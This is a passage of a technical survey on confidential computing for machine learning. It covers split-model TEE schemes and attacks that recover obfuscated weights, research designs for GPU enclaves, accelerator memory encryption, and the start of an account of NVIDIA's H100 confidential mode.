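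In the earlier example, x = (5, 6), the weight columns are (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the correct answer is (23, 34). If the mask is (2, 1) and the secret numbers are 3 and 5, the scrambled columns are 3×(1, 3) + (2, 1) = (5, 10) and 5×(2, 4) + (2, 1) = (12, 21). The GPU multiplies *x* by the two scrambled columns and the mask, and returns 85, 186 and 16. The secure world then computes (85 − 16)/3 = 23 and (186 − 16)/5 = 34.

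An attacker who saw enough true inputs and outputs of a layer could solve for its weights, so ShadowNet also blinds the data between layers, as Slalom does. On a phone chip, MobileNet took 155 milliseconds per image on the unprotected CPU and 439 with ShadowNet, including about 200 to load fresh blinding values. Using the GPU only cut this to 401 milliseconds. Across four classifiers, ShadowNet added between 61% and 221% to inference time on the CPU. The GPU made one of them, ResNet-44, slower, because the work had to switch between the two worlds 44 times per image.

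Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only the scrambled weights cannot tell which of the many possible originals produced them. They then conjectured that stealing the model would take about as many queries as stealing it through the app's ordinary outputs. But the proof assumes that all the possible originals are equally likely, and an attacker who already has a rough idea of the weights can rule out nearly all of them.

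### Public models fill in the hidden part

Attackers often have a rough idea of the hidden weights, because companies rarely train a network from scratch. They usually download a public pre-trained model and fine-tune it, or continue training it on their own data, which changes most weights only slightly. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested an attack that uses this similarity against split models. The attacker builds a surrogate by combining the weights visible on the GPU with the public model's weights in place of the hidden ones. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the victim model's outputs, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples.

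They tested one scheme for each of five approaches. These were the three above, plus Serdab, which hides the first layers, and SOTER, Shen and colleagues' scaling scheme. The table's two accuracy columns are for the classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A random guess about membership is right 50% of the time. The last column compares the surrogate's accuracy with what the attacker achieves when the whole model is in the TEE, averaged over twelve combinations of network and dataset.

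| Scheme | What the TEE hides | Surrogate's accuracy | Membership inference | Stealing, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 82.8% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 81.1% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 82.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 67.6% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | 20% of layers | 79.3% | 76.3% | 3.76 |
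| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers and scrambling keys | 78.5% | 83.7% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | Private slices and non-linear layers | 10.9% | 50.0% | 1.23 |
| Full protection | Whole model | 15.4% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

All five schemes leaked most of what they were meant to protect, and ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of ShadowNet's scrambled weights. Their result for DarkneTZ contradicts that of Mo and colleagues, who found that attacks on it did no better than random guessing. The results probably differ because Mo and colleagues did not consider an attacker who first rebuilds the missing layer from a public model.

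Hiding more of the network can reduce model stealing to the level of full protection, but the four schemes with an adjustable share had to put on average between 82% and 95% of the computation in the TEE to do so. The required share was also unpredictable. For AlexNet with its last layers hidden, it was 39% on two datasets and 100% on the other two, so a company would have to run the attacks on its own model to find out how much to hide.

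### TEESlice: separate first, then train

Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to the order of work. In all five schemes, the company trains the whole network on private data before deciding what to hide, and by then the private data has influenced every weight. Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the network before training. It keeps the weights of a public model, the backbone, fixed and attaches small pieces called slices, which carry data from one backbone layer to a later one. It trains only the slices on the private data, then removes the least important ones a few at a time and retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy.

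On the device, the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear functions, and the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers. The GPU holds only weights that anyone can download. Blinding hides the data that passes between the two, and Freivalds' check detects wrong results from the GPU.

On average, only 5% of the computation stayed in the TEE. Surrogates were slightly more accurate than under full protection, but the difference was not statistically significant in a further test with up to 30,000 queries. The protected networks were on average almost as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned ones. The largest drop in accuracy was for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, from 79.9% to 76.8%, although the pruning was supposed to tolerate a loss of only 1%.

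Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a desktop PC with Intel SGX and a GTX 1080 GPU, not on a phone. TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 2 to 8 when the whole network ran in the enclave and 103 to 495 when it ran on the unprotected GPU. The GPU accounted for under 3% of the running time. A phone's secure world has much less memory than SGX, so these speeds may not carry over to phones. The blinding needs the same advance preparation as Slalom's.

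*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to language models using LoRA, a common technique that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. These weights go in the TEE. This suits a company whose secret is its fine-tuning, but it doesn't help one that trained the whole network itself, because such a network has no public part to leave on the GPU.

### Attacks on scrambled weights in 2025 and 2026

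Scrambling remained attractive because it works on a network that has already been trained. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found properties of the weights that scrambling preserves.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) broke five schemes by comparing the directions of weight columns. A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Scaling changes its length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. For example, multiplying the column (1, 3) by 3 gives (3, 9), which points the same way. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction either, so each scrambled column still points in nearly the same direction as its counterpart in the public model. Wang and colleagues used this to match the columns with over 98% accuracy. Their surrogate models were 1.67 times as accurate as those of an attacker without access to the weights, compared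 with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

They proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret arrow *v* to each column:

w̄_i = p_i w_i + q_i v

Here p_i and q_i are secret numbers. This changes the direction of every vector, and the TEE needs only one extra product, *x* times *v*, to undo it. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

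*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., August 2026) showed that ArrowCloak fails because all the columns share the same *v*. An attacker can learn little about *v* from one column, but can recover it from hundreds of columns that each contain some of it, and then remove it. The attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six tests without querying the victim model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

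The cryptographic argument had a separate flaw. Proving that a scheme is as hard to break as Learning with Errors requires showing that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve Learning with Errors. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote their scheme to look like that problem, which doesn't prove that it is hard to break. Using more secret arrows helped only partly. With 512 of them, the rebuilt version of BERT, a language model, agreed with the original on 48% of inputs in a two-way sentiment test, no better than chance. But Liu and colleagues could still match 99.98% of the columns, and each added arrow increases the TEE's work.

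Xiong et al. (2025), in *LoRO*, hid the weights under a dense mask built from a few secret columns. They reported that inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times for a whole model in the TEE, and that stealing did no better than with full protection. In September 2026 Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, broke this scheme and four others, including ArrowCloak, with one method. They observed that the schemes combine only four operations, and that any combination can be written as

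(W + S + L) D Π

where *S* changes a few entries, *L* is a mask built from a few secret columns, *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. None of the four mixes the weight columns with one another, so their directions can be recovered. Some schemes change their masks regularly to stop an attacker from studying any one of them. This backfired, because comparing several versions of the same weights under different masks helps to separate the two. Averaged over ten tests, the surrogates reached between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, depending on the scheme. An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.1%, and one with no access to them 62.5%.

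Another attack does not require a public model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines systems that save time by reusing precomputed secret noise. Reusing the noise breaks the rule that blinding values must be used only once. An attacker who isolates it can obtain the protected model and make wrong answers pass the integrity check.

### Which schemes still stand

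Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger scrambling that mixes both the rows and the columns. Against it, their own attack did no better on average than one without the weights. They explicitly do not claim that the scheme is secure in general, since they didn't adapt the attack to it. The scheme was also slow. In a Python prototype, one of BERT's twelve blocks took about 0.9 seconds, of which the GPU's arithmetic took 5 milliseconds.

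*GROUPCOVER* (2024) also mixes columns within groups. Wang and colleagues found that it was the only one of eight earlier schemes to hide directions, but the TEE still has to do much of the multiplication that splitting was meant to move to the GPU. *Amulet* (2025) includes a mathematical proof that its scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. It enters the TEE only twice per inference and takes up to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected GPU. No one seems to have broken these schemes so far, but Amulet and Zhou and colleagues' design are too recent for that to mean much.

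TEESlice makes the most convincing case for leaving weights exposed on the GPU. Those weights were never trained on private data, so they contain nothing private. Most other designs had only measurements of what exposed weights reveal, which cover only the attacks their designers thought to try. ArrowCloak had a much more complicated argument, which turned out to be wrong. TEESlice still depends on proper blinding to protect the data passing between the GPU and the TEE.

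Some researchers have stopped splitting models. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, ran entire models inside Arm's newer TEE, which protects a whole virtual machine, and measured an overhead of at most 22%. One of them, Hamed Haddadi, had also worked on DarkneTZ. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a design for protecting language models within TrustZone. GPUs with their own TEE would also remove the need to split, but they are too expensive for most users' devices. Li and colleagues put the price of NVIDIA's H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a GeForce RTX 4090, which has no TEE.

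## Research designs for enclaves inside accelerators (2018 to 2023)

If the GPU had its own TEE, the hospital could encrypt its scans for the GPU itself, and the company could do the same with its weights. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups worked out how to build such a GPU, or how to get the same effect from existing ones.

The main obstacle to building enclaves inside GPUs was the driver, which on an ordinary server allocates GPU memory to each program. It records the allocations in page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations and provide most of the separation between users' data. An administrator who controls the driver can add an entry that gives a malicious program access to another user's data. The administrator can also read GPU memory from the CPU, because PCIe makes the GPU's registers and memory available at ordinary CPU addresses.

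### Graviton: a new command processor

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed taking control of the page tables away from the driver. Every GPU has a command processor, a small unit that receives commands from the CPU and passes them to the parts that compute and copy. Graviton changes this unit and the PCIe controller but leaves the cores and the memory system unchanged, because extra checks there would slow every calculation. The user's software runs in a CPU TEE and sets up a protected session.

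1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each GPU and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
2. Each time the GPU starts, it generates a new attestation key and signs it with the burned-in key. A certificate authority checks the signature against the manufacturer's list and issues a certificate.
3. The hospital's software sends the GPU a public key. The command processor opens a channel, which is a queue of commands with its own memory addresses, and generates a secret key for it.
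4. The command processor encrypts the channel key so that only the hospital's software can read it. It returns the result in a signed report that also gives the firmware version and whether debugging is on.
5. The hospital's software checks the report and then encrypts every command with AES-GCM, using a counter as the IV.

Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region. Only the GPU's engines can access the protected region, and only the command processor can access the hidden region. The hidden region stores the channel keys and a table of who owns each 4-kilobyte page. The table resembles the one in AMD's SEV-SNP and takes up 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

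The driver still chooses where to put data, but it has to send each change to the command processor, which rejects any page that already belongs to someone else. To take a page back, the driver needs an authorisation code that only the holder of the channel key can compute. After each allocation, the command processor sends the hospital's software an authenticated summary so that the software can confirm its memory is in the protected region. A hostile driver can still end the session, but the command processor wipes the memory before anyone else can use it.

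In designing Graviton, Volos and colleagues assumed an attacker with physical access who can tap the PCIe connection and the host's memory. They trusted the GPU's own memory because server GPUs have their memory chips in the same sealed package as the processor, where probing them is extremely difficult. Graviton therefore leaves that memory unencrypted, as does NVIDIA's later design.

No GPU with these features existed, so Volos and colleagues emulated one. Each new command triggered an interrupt on an NVIDIA Titan Black, and the host computer processed the command in place of the command processor. Training a small image classifier this way took 53% longer than normal. Most of the extra time was spent checking and decrypting commands, because the job launches many very short programs and the emulator needed 3 microseconds to decrypt each command. When they replaced this step with a delay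 of about 30 nanoseconds, their estimate for a hardware decryption engine, the total overhead fell to 17%.

The overhead was 33% for a network trained on handwritten digits and 26% for a program that prices financial options. Encrypting traffic was the largest source of overhead for the neural networks, while most of the options program's overhead came from setting up the session. Copying 64 MB to the GPU took 177 milliseconds instead of 11, partly because the GPU had no hardware support for AES and had to decrypt in software. The figures of 17% to 33% are therefore estimates for a chip that had not been built. They also leave out the overhead of running the hospital's software in a CPU enclave, which the prototype did not do.

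### HIX: a locked path to the GPU

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, a design that changes the hardware on the CPU's side and leaves the GPU unchanged. HIX moves the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave. New processor instructions register the GPU's control addresses to this enclave, and the processor then blocks other software from using them.

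The operating system could still redirect the traffic, because PCIe connects devices through a tree of switches and privileged software can rewrite their routes. In HIX, once the driver enclave starts, the hub that joins the CPU to the tree discards any request to change the path to the GPU. The enclave also checks the GPU's start-up code and resets the chip, which clears anything an attacker planted earlier. If an administrator kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until someone restarts the whole machine, which erases the GPU's memory.

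The hospital's program runs in a second enclave. This enclave, the driver enclave and the GPU agree on one shared key, so the program encrypts each scan once and only the GPU decrypts it.

Jang and colleagues emulated the new CPU features in a virtual machine connected to a real GPU, a GTX 580, which they chose because an open-source driver supported it. Nine general-purpose benchmark programs ran 26.8% slower on average. The slowdown depended mostly on how much computing the GPU did for each byte it received. Multiplying two large matrices took 6% longer, but adding them took more than twice as long. Addition needs so little arithmetic that encryption took most of the time. The benchmark that slowed the most sent 256 MB to the GPU for a short calculation and took 2.5 times as long.

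HIX protects only against software attacks, such as those by a cloud administrator working remotely. The GPU's memory holds plaintext, and commands rely on the locked route for protection, so someone with physical access to the server could attach a device to the PCIe connection and inject commands. Jang and colleagues accepted this limitation to use an unmodified GPU.

### Honeycomb: checking GPU programs before they run

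A third approach inspects the software that runs on existing hardware. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyses the machine code of each GPU program before it runs and admits the program only if it can prove that the program will stay within its permitted memory.

A GPU program runs as thousands of threads, which all follow the same instructions but work on different data. Suppose that a program fills an array, and that thread number *t* writes four bytes at the address

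base + 4t

If there are 128 blocks of 256 threads, *t* goes from 0 to 32,767, so the program writes to exactly 131,072 bytes. Honeycomb's validator derives this formula from the machine code, along with a condition on how close *base* may be to the end of the program's private memory. The validator does this analysis once, when the program loads. At each launch, a monitor only compares the actual value of *base* with the condition.

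Validating memory addresses before a program runs works well for neural networks because matrix multiplication accesses memory in regular patterns. It fails when a program reads a number from memory and uses it as an address, since the validator cannot determine that address in advance. The developer then has to add a check that runs inside the program.

Two small monitors enforce the rest. One runs inside the user's confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the operating system, and allows only validated programs to launch. The other runs beneath the GPU driver and records who owns each page of GPU memory, much as Graviton's command processor does. Neither the driver nor the compiler has to be trustworthy. The trusted software is about 83,000 lines, one-eighteenth as many as the relevant parts of Linux with its AMD driver. While modelling how that driver starts the GPU,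 Mai and colleagues found five security bugs, which the driver's developers confirmed and fixed.

On an AMD RX 6900 XT, BERT ran about 2% slower and training a small GPT-2 model did not slow down. Across 23 programs, running times ranged from 0.89 to 1.27 times normal. Some programs sped up because the replacement driver was simpler than AMD's. Checking all 73 GPU programs in the GPT-2 job took 162 milliseconds. The approach also lets programs that do not trust each other exchange plaintext inside GPU memory, up to 529 times faster than through an encrypted buffer on the host.

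These are the best speeds of any design here, but the prototype ran the driver's virtual machine without the SEV-SNP protection the design calls for, because Mai and colleagues could not yet pass the GPU into a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. To withstand physical attacks, Honeycomb also needs either a secure PCIe connection or equipment that detects tampering with the server.

### SAGE and StrongBox

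In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) tried to use timing to attest an NVIDIA A100 GPU without relying on any secret key inside it. An SGX enclave in the same server sends the GPU a small program and a random challenge, and the program uses the challenge to compute a checksum of its own code. The enclave accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives within a time limit.

The time limit works because the program is meant to be as fast as possible and to use every processor and register on the chip. An attacker who had altered the code would need extra steps to fake the checksum, such as redirecting each memory read to a clean copy, and the chip has no spare capacity for them. A value that does not fit in the registers spills into slower memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. After the checksum passes, the program verifies the user's code, agrees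 on a key with the enclave and accepts only commands authenticated with that key.

SAGE's method is fragile because the enclave must know the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed, and the check must run on the fastest GPU in the machine, since a faster one could fake the answer in time. SAGE also trusts the GPU's driver and runtime software, which run on the host outside the enclave. This is a large concession for a scheme meant to resist a malicious host, and Ivanov and colleagues left moving the software into SGX to future work.

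StrongBox brings GPU protection to phones and other small Arm devices, where the GPU shares main memory with the CPU. Wang, Deng and colleagues, in *Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs*, describe an extended version of their 2022 design. The driver stays in the normal world and prepares each task with its data still encrypted. A small program in TrustZone's most privileged layer then does the following:

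- It blocks the operating system from the GPU's controls and from the task's memory, using an address-translation feature that most such devices have but leave switched off.
- It checks that no other task is running and that the page tables contain no suspicious entries.
- It decrypts the data, verifies the code and starts the task.
- When the GPU finishes, it encrypts the results and returns control to the driver.

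StrongBox slowed six benchmark programs by between 4.7% and 15.3% on a development board with an Arm Mali GPU. It adds fewer than 2,000 lines of code, while an earlier approach moved a driver of about 30,000 lines into the secure world. A company could use StrongBox to run its whole tumour-finding network on a phone's GPU without splitting the model. However, the threat model excludes physical attacks, and the plaintext sits in the phone's ordinary memory while a task runs, which is a serious gap when the attacker owns the phone.

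### Classifying images from timing alone

Graviton, HIX, Honeycomb and StrongBox all exclude side channels from their threat models. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia et al., 2020) showed how much a host could learn through these channels even if every byte were encrypted.

A GPU runs a neural network as a series of short programs, roughly one for each layer, and the CPU can see when each one finishes. Hunt and colleagues recorded these times while ResNet50 processed photographs from ImageNet, then trained a second classifier to guess each photograph's category from the times alone. With two categories it was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 55% with three categories and 42% with four. When the GPU processed 32 images of the same category together, accuracy with four categories rose to 65%, because a larger batch amplifies the timing differences between categories.

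Hunt and colleagues think the timing differences probably come from multiplication by zero, which may take a different time from other multiplications. This weakens Tramèr and Boneh's argument that timing matters little for neural networks, since identical operations can take slightly different times. In a hospital, such an attack might distinguish scans with a tumour from scans without one, though Hunt and colleagues did not test medical images. The attack was much weaker in preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs than on the AMD GPUs they used, and the total time for the whole network revealed very little. Researchers have since found timing leaks in commercial confidential GPUs too.

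Telekine is a defence that makes the traffic to and from a cloud GPU look the same whatever the data. The customer's program and the GPU's runtime software run on the customer's own computer instead of the cloud server, and that computer sends encrypted commands to the GPU over the internet. In the machine-learning tests, Telekine sent 512 commands of 320 bytes each every 15 milliseconds, and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. When there was no real work to send, it sent dummy commands and data.

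Even on a fixed schedule, a data transfer normally waits for the previous calculation to finish, and the host could time the wait. Telekine therefore puts transfers and calculations in separate queues. If a calculation needs data that has not arrived, a small program on the GPU waits for it, where the host cannot observe the wait. To collect a result, the hospital's computer keeps copying back the same buffer on schedule until it finds a tag showing that the calculation has finished.

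Training three image classifiers took 10% to 22% longer over a simulated connection with a 10-millisecond round trip. The schedule used 533 megabits per second the whole time. Classifying images with ResNet50 over the same connection was much slower for small batches:

| Images per batch | Without protection | With Telekine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 273 ms | 13.7 times |
| 8 | 42 ms | 270 ms | 6.4 times |
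| 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms | 1.7 times |
| 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms | 1.2 times |

A quarter of a second is acceptable for a doctor waiting for one scan, but not for software that must make many small requests in a row. The schedule can also reveal the general type of work, since Hunt and colleagues used different schedules for neural networks and graph algorithms. Telekine needs a GPU with its own TEE, and none existed in 2020, so they only modelled the overhead of encrypting commands. Their design also has requirements that Graviton's did not, such as hiding the signal that a calculation has finished and accepting dummy commands.

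### The cost of encrypting an accelerator's memory

Trusting the GPU's memory makes sense when the memory shares a package with the processor. But many consumer GPUs, including the card that Mai and colleagues tested, have separate memory chips on the circuit board, as do many accelerators built for neural networks. An attacker with the right equipment can tap the connections to those chips, so the accelerator has to encrypt its memory.

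Encryption that also detects replays can work like AES-GCM, with each memory block's address and a version number *v* in place of the IV and the block counter:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, v)

Like an IV, the version must never repeat, so it increases with every write. The chip needs each block's version to decrypt that block later, but a 16 GB memory contains about 268 million 64-byte blocks, far too many for the chip to hold all their versions. The chip therefore stores the versions in the same exposed memory as the data, along with an authentication tag for each block.

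If version numbers are stored in off-chip memory, an attacker could restore an old block together with its old tag and version number, which would all match. To prevent this, the chip builds a hash tree. It hashes small groups of version numbers, then groups of those hashes, and so on until a single hash remains, which it keeps on the chip. Restoring any old version number would change that last hash. If each hash covers eight items, a tree over 268 million version numbers has about ten levels. The chip caches recently used parts of the tree, but some reads still need several extra memory accesses.

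This suits GPUs badly because a GPU running thousands of threads can tolerate delays but needs all its memory bandwidth, and the version numbers, tags and hashes use some of it. *LITE* (Yudha, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes two attempts to reduce this traffic. GPU programs often write a whole array at once, which gives many blocks the same version number, so Common Counters lets the chip store that number once for all of them. A later scheme, PSSM, reduces the traffic further, and *LITE* reports its overhead as 16% in simulation.

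If the CPU and the GPU encrypt their memories separately, data going from one to the other has to be decrypted, encrypted for the journey, decrypted again and re-encrypted. The LITE paper reports that this added 60% to running times on average, and that the slowest program took 4.2 times as long. LITE gives both chips a shared key and the same encryption method, and lets GPU programs decrypt the data just before using it. Programs with regular memory access patterns ran only 1.1% slower, but irregular ones ran 56% slower. LITE can use AES-XTS, the method in server CPUs, which needs no version numbers or hash tree. However, it assumes that a physical attacker only reads memory and does not change it.

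Chips designed for neural networks can avoid storing version numbers in memory because their reads and writes are predictable. For example, the weights are written once, when the model loads, so their version number stays at 1. If the chip writes each layer's output once per image, it can compute that output's version number from the number of images processed. One counter on the chip can then replace millions in memory. The hash tree also becomes unnecessary because no version number leaves the chip. A replayed block fails its tag check because its tag was computed with an older version number.

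*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) generates version numbers from information on the chip. It also protects data in the large pieces that an accelerator moves at a time, rather than in small blocks. Hua, Umar and colleagues reported an overhead of less than 1% for both inference and training, and applied the same idea to video decoding and genome sequence alignment.

The same four researchers built a complete accelerator in *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020). Its instruction set keeps data confidential even if the host sends malicious instructions, so the user has to trust only the accelerator, not a CPU TEE as well. They implemented it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, and measured an overhead of about 3% for inference. These results are much better than those for GPUs, but they depend on a predictable schedule, and a GPU cannot rely on one if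 it has to run any program its users write.

### Why the designs stayed in the laboratory

None of these designs reached customers in its original form, mainly because the researchers did not control the chips. Graviton needs the manufacturer to burn a secret key into every GPU and maintain a list of public keys. Hunt and colleagues pointed out that a GPU's command processor runs firmware on a programmable controller, so much of Graviton could in principle be added through a firmware update. But GPUs check a cryptographic signature on their firmware, as Mai and colleagues describe for AMD's, so an outsider cannot install a modified version. HIX would need a CPU maker to add new instructions and change the PCIe hub. Designs that involve both chips are harder still, because the CPU and GPU often come from different companies with different timetables.

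Researchers who changed only software ran into missing documentation. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the A100's instruction format because NVIDIA provided no tools for writing code at that level. Mai and colleagues found no public specification of how the RX 6900 XT starts up, so they recorded a normal start and treated it as correct. Hunt and colleagues used AMD GPUs because NVIDIA officially supported only closed-source drivers. Much of this work would have to be repeated for each new generation of GPUs, and a manufacturer's update could break it.

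Microsoft, where Volos and Vaswani worked, later partnered with the chipmaker Graphcore to add similar protection to Graphcore's processor. In 2022, NVIDIA announced the H100, a GPU with a built-in TEE.

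## NVIDIA's H100 and confidential mode (2022 to 2024)

The H100's protection grew out of a feature for playing films. Studios don't want people to copy decoded pictures out of a GPU's memory, so NVIDIA gave its GPUs an area of memory called the video protected region. Any part of the chip that reads from this region triggers a fault if it then tries to write outside it. The only exception is a secured display engine, which sends the pictures to the screen.

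NVIDIA's engineers realised that a similar rule could protect a customer's data. They wrote new firmware for the A100, the H100's predecessor, that set aside a region of GPU memory for private computation. Only SEC2, a small security processor on the chip, could send data out of this region, and it encrypted the data first. They called the feature Ampere Protected Memory, after the A100's architecture. Some cloud customers got it as a preview, and Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* describes it as a first step towards confidential computing on GPUs.

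Ampere Protected Memory kept data confidential but not code, and it did not protect the integrity of either. On such a GPU, a cloud administrator could not read the hospital's scans but could still read the company's GPU program. The administrator could also alter the program or the data, which might make the network miss a tumour. According to Microsoft, a complete design would still need a driver that checks the GPU's attestation and encrypts all traffic between the CPU and the GPU, hardware that encrypts the links between GPUs, and operating systems and hypervisors that support attaching a GPU to a CPU TEE.

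The H100 provided most of this, although NVIDIA's confidential computing team requested the necessary hardware late in the chip's development. NVIDIA did not add encrypted links between GPUs until the next generation.

NVIDIA opened the H100's confidential mode (CC mode) to early users on 25 July 2023. The general release followed in February 2024 with version 12.4 of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and NVIDIA announced it on its developer blog on 25 April. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, made confidential virtual machines with H100s generally available on 24 September 2024, according to *General Availability* (Hande, 2024). It was the first cloud provider to do so.

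The general release allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, did not support graphics programs, and capped the number of CUDA contexts (separate working sessions on the GPU) at 18 (NVIDIA, 2024).

### Starting the GPU

Suppose the company now runs its tumour-finding network on a rented server with one H100. The GPU's driver has to run inside a CPU TEE, so the company also needs a confidential virtual machine that uses AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

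The host turns on confidential mode by setting a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the setting takes effect when the host resets the GPU. The host is untrusted, but the GPU's attestation report shows whether the mode is on, so users can check before sending any sensitive data.

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of what happens next. In a developer forum thread, *About CE and SEC2*, an NVIDIA representative told a user that the company does not document these components further. Much of the detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University that later appeared at the MLSys 2026 conference. Gu, Valdez and colleagues modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

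Several small processors manage the H100, separately from the cores that do the arithmetic. They start in a fixed order, and each runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Unchangeable code in the chip checks the signature on its firmware. Some circuit boards also have a separate security chip, which checks the same firmware beforehand.
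2. The driver puts the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the whole GPU, in shared memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first part, with the hashes and signatures needed to check it.
3. The FSP copies in that first part, verifies its signature and runs it.
4. The first part copies in the rest of the GSP's firmware and verifies it, and the GSP starts.
5. SEC2 starts last. It handles much of the security work in confidential mode.

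The host can alter the GSP's firmware while it is in shared memory, but the signature check will then fail. The order of the steps comes from an NVIDIA engineer's answer in another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Gu and colleagues could confirm the steps up to the GSP from the driver's code, but they could not observe the handover from the GSP to SEC2, which happens inside the chip.

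On GPUs from the A100's generation, the driver had to extract firmware from the GPU's start-up code and coordinate several start-up stages on two processors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Starting with the H100's generation, the driver sends a message to the FSP instead.

### The firewall

In confidential mode, the GPU's firmware blocks most of the access to the GPU's control registers and memory that an administrator normally has over PCIe. According to NVIDIA, the firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory, sets up a hardware firewall, and then turns on the PCIe connection. The host therefore cannot use the connection before the firewall is in place.

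The firewall hides most control registers and blocks the host and other GPUs connected over NVLink from the protected region, which takes up most of the H100's 80 GB of memory. The rest of the memory remains accessible from outside. Graviton, a 2018 design by Volos and colleagues, divided memory in much the same way.

Confidential mode also has to stop the GPU's own components from leaking data. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from reaching any other memory and raises a fault if it tries. Of the components that a customer's program can use directly, only the copy engines, which move data between memories, can cross the boundary. They encrypt whatever leaves the protected region, and decrypt and check whatever enters it. This resembles the rule for films, except that data leaves encrypted rather than through the display engine.

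NVIDIA also closed some less obvious routes. Technicians manage servers through a small separate computer on the motherboard, which normally gives them access to everything in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential mode this computer can read only anonymous information about the GPU's health. The mode also disables the chip's debugging port and its performance counters, which count events inside the GPU and could reveal what a program is doing.

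Developers need performance counters to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA provides a separate development mode that enables these counters. A host could try to spy on a customer by starting the GPU in this mode, but the attestation check would then fail.

### Agreeing on keys

The driver and the GSP next set up an encrypted session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard that lets a device prove its identity and agree on keys. They establish a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which is secure even if an eavesdropper records every message.

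For example, both sides publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The driver picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The GPU picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

driver: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2

GPU: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

The driver and the GPU now both have the secret 2, although neither sent it. The host has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, and would have to work out one of the two secret numbers to find the 2. That is easy here but infeasible at the sizes used in practice. The exchange does not prove who is at the other end, so a host could impersonate the GPU. The driver needs the GPU's identity certificate to rule this out.

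The two sides derive all their other keys from this one secret. Gu and colleagues found 44 of them on the H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands from the driver and the replies | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers for the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from the CPU | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory | 2 |
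| Copy engines | Other transfers to and from the GPU | 32 |

There are eight logical copy engines with four keys each. Two keys are for the customer's application, one for each direction of transfer, and the other two are for the driver in the operating system, split the same way. Several channels, or queues of work, can share one engine and its keys. Each channel counts its own messages and uses the counts as initialization vectors, so a message the host records and replays fails its tag check. Because channels on the same engine share keys, the scheme is safe only if no two of them ever use the same vector.

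The first general release could not replace encryption keys while a job was running. Customers worried about how much data one key had encrypted had to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one. If a copy engine ran out of initialization vectors, transfers failed and the application crashed. By August 2025, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's software replaced keys automatically.

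### How a scan reaches the GPU

The CPU does not let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory. Data therefore passes through a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the GPU, the virtual machine and the host can all access. A scan makes the journey in four steps:

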